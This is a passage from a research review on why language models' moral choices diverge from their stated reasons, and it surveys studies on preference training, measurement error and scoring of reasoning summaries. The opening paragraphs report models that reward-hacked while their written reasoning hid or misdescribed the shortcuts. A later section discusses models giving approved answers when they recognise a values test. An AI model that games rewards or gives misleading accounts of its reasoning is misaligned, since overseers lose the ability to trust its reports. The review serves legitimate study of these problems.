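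In a comparable run where the system giving the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change in wording. Developers can therefore make written reasoning look better while the behaviour gets worse.

This is only indirect evidence about moral reasons. The run was small, separate from Google's production models, and involved shortcuts rather than dilemmas. The penalty discouraged the model from mentioning something it did, whereas moral training would more likely encourage it to mention approved principles. Still, both the penalty and moral training could change how the model words its reasons without a matching change in its decisions.

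Reasoning can become misleading even without a penalty for mentioning shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from writing very differently than it did before training. The models learned to take shortcuts, but their reasoning described solving the problem properly. This may be because the penalty kept the reasoning close to ordinary problem-solving while the reward changed the solution.

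The closest evidence on moral questions comes from Samway and colleagues, who tested four models before and after preference training. In three of them, choices and reasons moved in opposite directions, as the moral ventriloquism hypothesis predicts.

But training didn't consistently change the reasons more than the choices. In OLMo 2 13B, the fall in CDGAP, the reason score, means that about 7% of the reasons switched moral category, while UTILITY, the choice score, rose by 6 percentage points. In Tülu 3 70B, the figures were about 2.5% and 8 points. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't support the idea that preference training changes the language but not the choices.

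Samway and colleagues also noticed that smaller models, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Gemma 3 4B, tended to give more consequentialist reasons than larger models in the same families. They suggest that developers may give small models less safety training. This is only a guess, and differences in ability could produce the same pattern.

### Giving the approved answer

A model may also respond differently because it recognises a test of its values. When Song and colleagues disguised questionnaire items, the answers were somewhat less uniform, which supports this explanation. But if models were simply giving approved answers to questionnaires, we would expect most of them to exaggerate the same socially desirable values and understate the same undesirable ones.

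Song and colleagues found that only two values shifted in the same direction between the questionnaire and the replies in all eight models. Power was more prominent in the replies, as we would expect if models understate their support for it when tested. Hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, was less prominent in the replies, which is harder to explain because it would be odd for answers biased toward social approval to exaggerate an interest in pleasure. For the other eight values, the direction varied from model to model.

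A model's recognition that it is being tested is a poor explanation for a mismatch between the answer and the justification in one response, such as saving the larger group but citing equality, because the model wrote both under the same test conditions. Recognition could still affect the two differently, for example if the model has learned approved ways to discuss a dilemma but no approved answer to it. To check this, researchers would need to vary how obvious the test is and score both parts of each response.

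### Error without a real gap

Some disagreement would occur even if a model's choices and reasons reflected exactly the same outlook. Suppose each scoring method puts a model in the wrong one of two categories 15% of the time, and their errors are independent. The two methods will disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255

They would give different labels to about a quarter of models without any real gap.

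Kocielnik and colleagues found that, across about 54 conditions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated attitude to honesty correlated at −0.73 with its behaviour in the same conversation. Random error can weaken a correlation, but it doesn't reliably reverse one, and it is very unlikely to produce one this strong if the true correlation is zero. A systematic problem with the questions or scoring could explain the result, or the model's answers and behaviour may really have moved in opposite directions.

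Researchers may also be scoring a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, and a summary can leave out a reason or make a confused argument look coherent. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five frontier models with and without extended thinking. Its data include full reasoning from DeepSeek and Qwen3.5 but only summaries for OpenAI's models.

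Scoring summaries instead of full reasoning may have distorted some of the results in *MoReBench*. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1 out of 100 for its summarized reasoning and 74.3 for its final responses, a gap of 38 points. The gap was only 8 points for Qwen3 235B, whose actual reasoning was available. The models differ in other ways, but Gemini's full reasoning may have covered more than its summaries show.

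### Which explanations fit which gaps?

These explanations can be true together, and different gaps between answers and justifications call for different combinations. When models save the larger group but appeal to equality, much of the mismatch could come from loose categories and from the fact that only the reason score includes dilemmas with equal groups, so the stated reasons need not be false.

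The same models give more consequentialist reasons when they decide first. The dilemmas, the categories and the models' training are the same in both conditions, so they are less able to explain this shift. The most natural explanation is that choosing an option first leads a model to justify it by its benefits. Unequal judge errors could also contribute.

The gap between questionnaires and advice needs yet another explanation. A questionnaire that collects only ratings contains no written reasons, so reasons invented to fit the ratings can't explain the gap. More likely explanations are recognisable items, unreliable scores and real differences between the tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues' results point to another possible cause, since earlier text in a conversation can create agreement that disappears in a new one.

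On current evidence, loose categories and measurement error are the best-supported explanations for the moral results. The same principle can support either option, and the studies have many identifiable sources of error. There is strong evidence from other tasks that models leave out influences on their answers when they explain them, and that training can make their reasoning misleading. Both probably happen with moral questions too, but we don't know how often.

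Researchers could test whether preference training gives a model moral language without making its choices depend on it. They could give an open model the same dilemmas before and after training, and replace its reasoning with passages that state a principle but no conclusion. If the trained model wrote about rights more often, but passages about rights affected its choices less than they did before training, that would be good evidence that training had this effect. If the passages affected its choices more, the new language would have some influence on what the model chooses.
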